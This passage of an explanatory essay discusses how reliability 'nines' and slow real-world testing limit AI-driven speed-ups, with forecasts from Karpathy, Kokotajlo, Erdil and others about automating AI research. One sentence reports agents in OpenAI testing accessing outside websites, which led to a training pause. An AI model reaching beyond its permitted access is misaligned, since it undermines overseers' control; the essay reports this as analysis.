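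Karpathy accepts that AI helps to build AI. He told Patel that compilers, search engines and code completion had also helped engineers build better tools, so an "intelligence explosion" had been under way for decades and would look like "business as usual". This is a useful caution, because the time each nine took in the past already reflects some improvement in tools, but it doesn't rule out faster improvement.

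Real-world testing may be a firmer limit. Suppose the engineering for each nine takes 12 months, and testing takes one month for the second nine and then ten times as long for each nine as for the one before. The last two columns show what happens if AI makes the engineering eight times as fast but can't shorten the tests.

| Nine | Engineering | Testing | Total at the old pace | Total with faster engineering | Speed-up |
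|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 12 months | 1 month | 13 months | 2.5 months | 5.2 times |
| Third | 12 months | 10 months | 22 months | 11.5 months | 1.9 times |
| Fourth | 12 months | 100 months | 112 months | 101.5 months | 1.1 times |

For much digital work, a company could avoid this by testing thousands of copies at once. This is harder when results take months to appear, as with a new drug or a business decision, or when a person has to judge every answer. How much AI can speed up the later nines therefore depends on how much of the testing would stay slow even with more computing.

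AI research itself may not need many nines. If nine in ten of the experiments an agent proposes fail, the agent has only 0.05 nines of reliability, but it can still be worth running if the experiments are cheap and a good result is easy to recognise. The march of nines is therefore weaker evidence against a rapid acceleration in AI research than against the rapid replacement of surgeons or pilots. But research can go wrong in ways that are hard to undo. OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems after agents in testing accessed outside websites, and Bloomberg reports that it resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

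The argument matters more for how quickly AI could change the economy. Patel told Karpathy that human-level AI would be like adding billions of workers, and might raise economic growth as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karpathy expected AI to spread gradually and growth to stay at about 2%, as it had when computers and mobile phones arrived. If every agent needs supervision, the number of supervisors limits what billions of copies can do. In the insurance example, each claim still takes about 20 minutes of somebody's time, so agents can at most triple what each person gets done. If people could instantly identify the claims the agent got wrong and had to handle only those, an agent with one nine would multiply their output by ten, and one with two nines by a hundred.

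Forecasters who expect an early acceleration usually expect it to come from automating AI research. Alberto reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a chance of more than 60% that AI would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argued that companies would more likely than not fully automate AI research in 2027. He expected the resulting speed-up to remove many of current systems' weaknesses, such as needing so much data to learn something (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

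Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed with him in the same discussion. Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that, within three years, AI systems would speed up AI research enough to make years of progress in months without additional chips. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil mainly doubted it because there isn't enough evidence for such a powerful feedback loop, rather than because each nine takes too long. His median date for full automation is 2040, a few years later than Karpathy's decade would imply.
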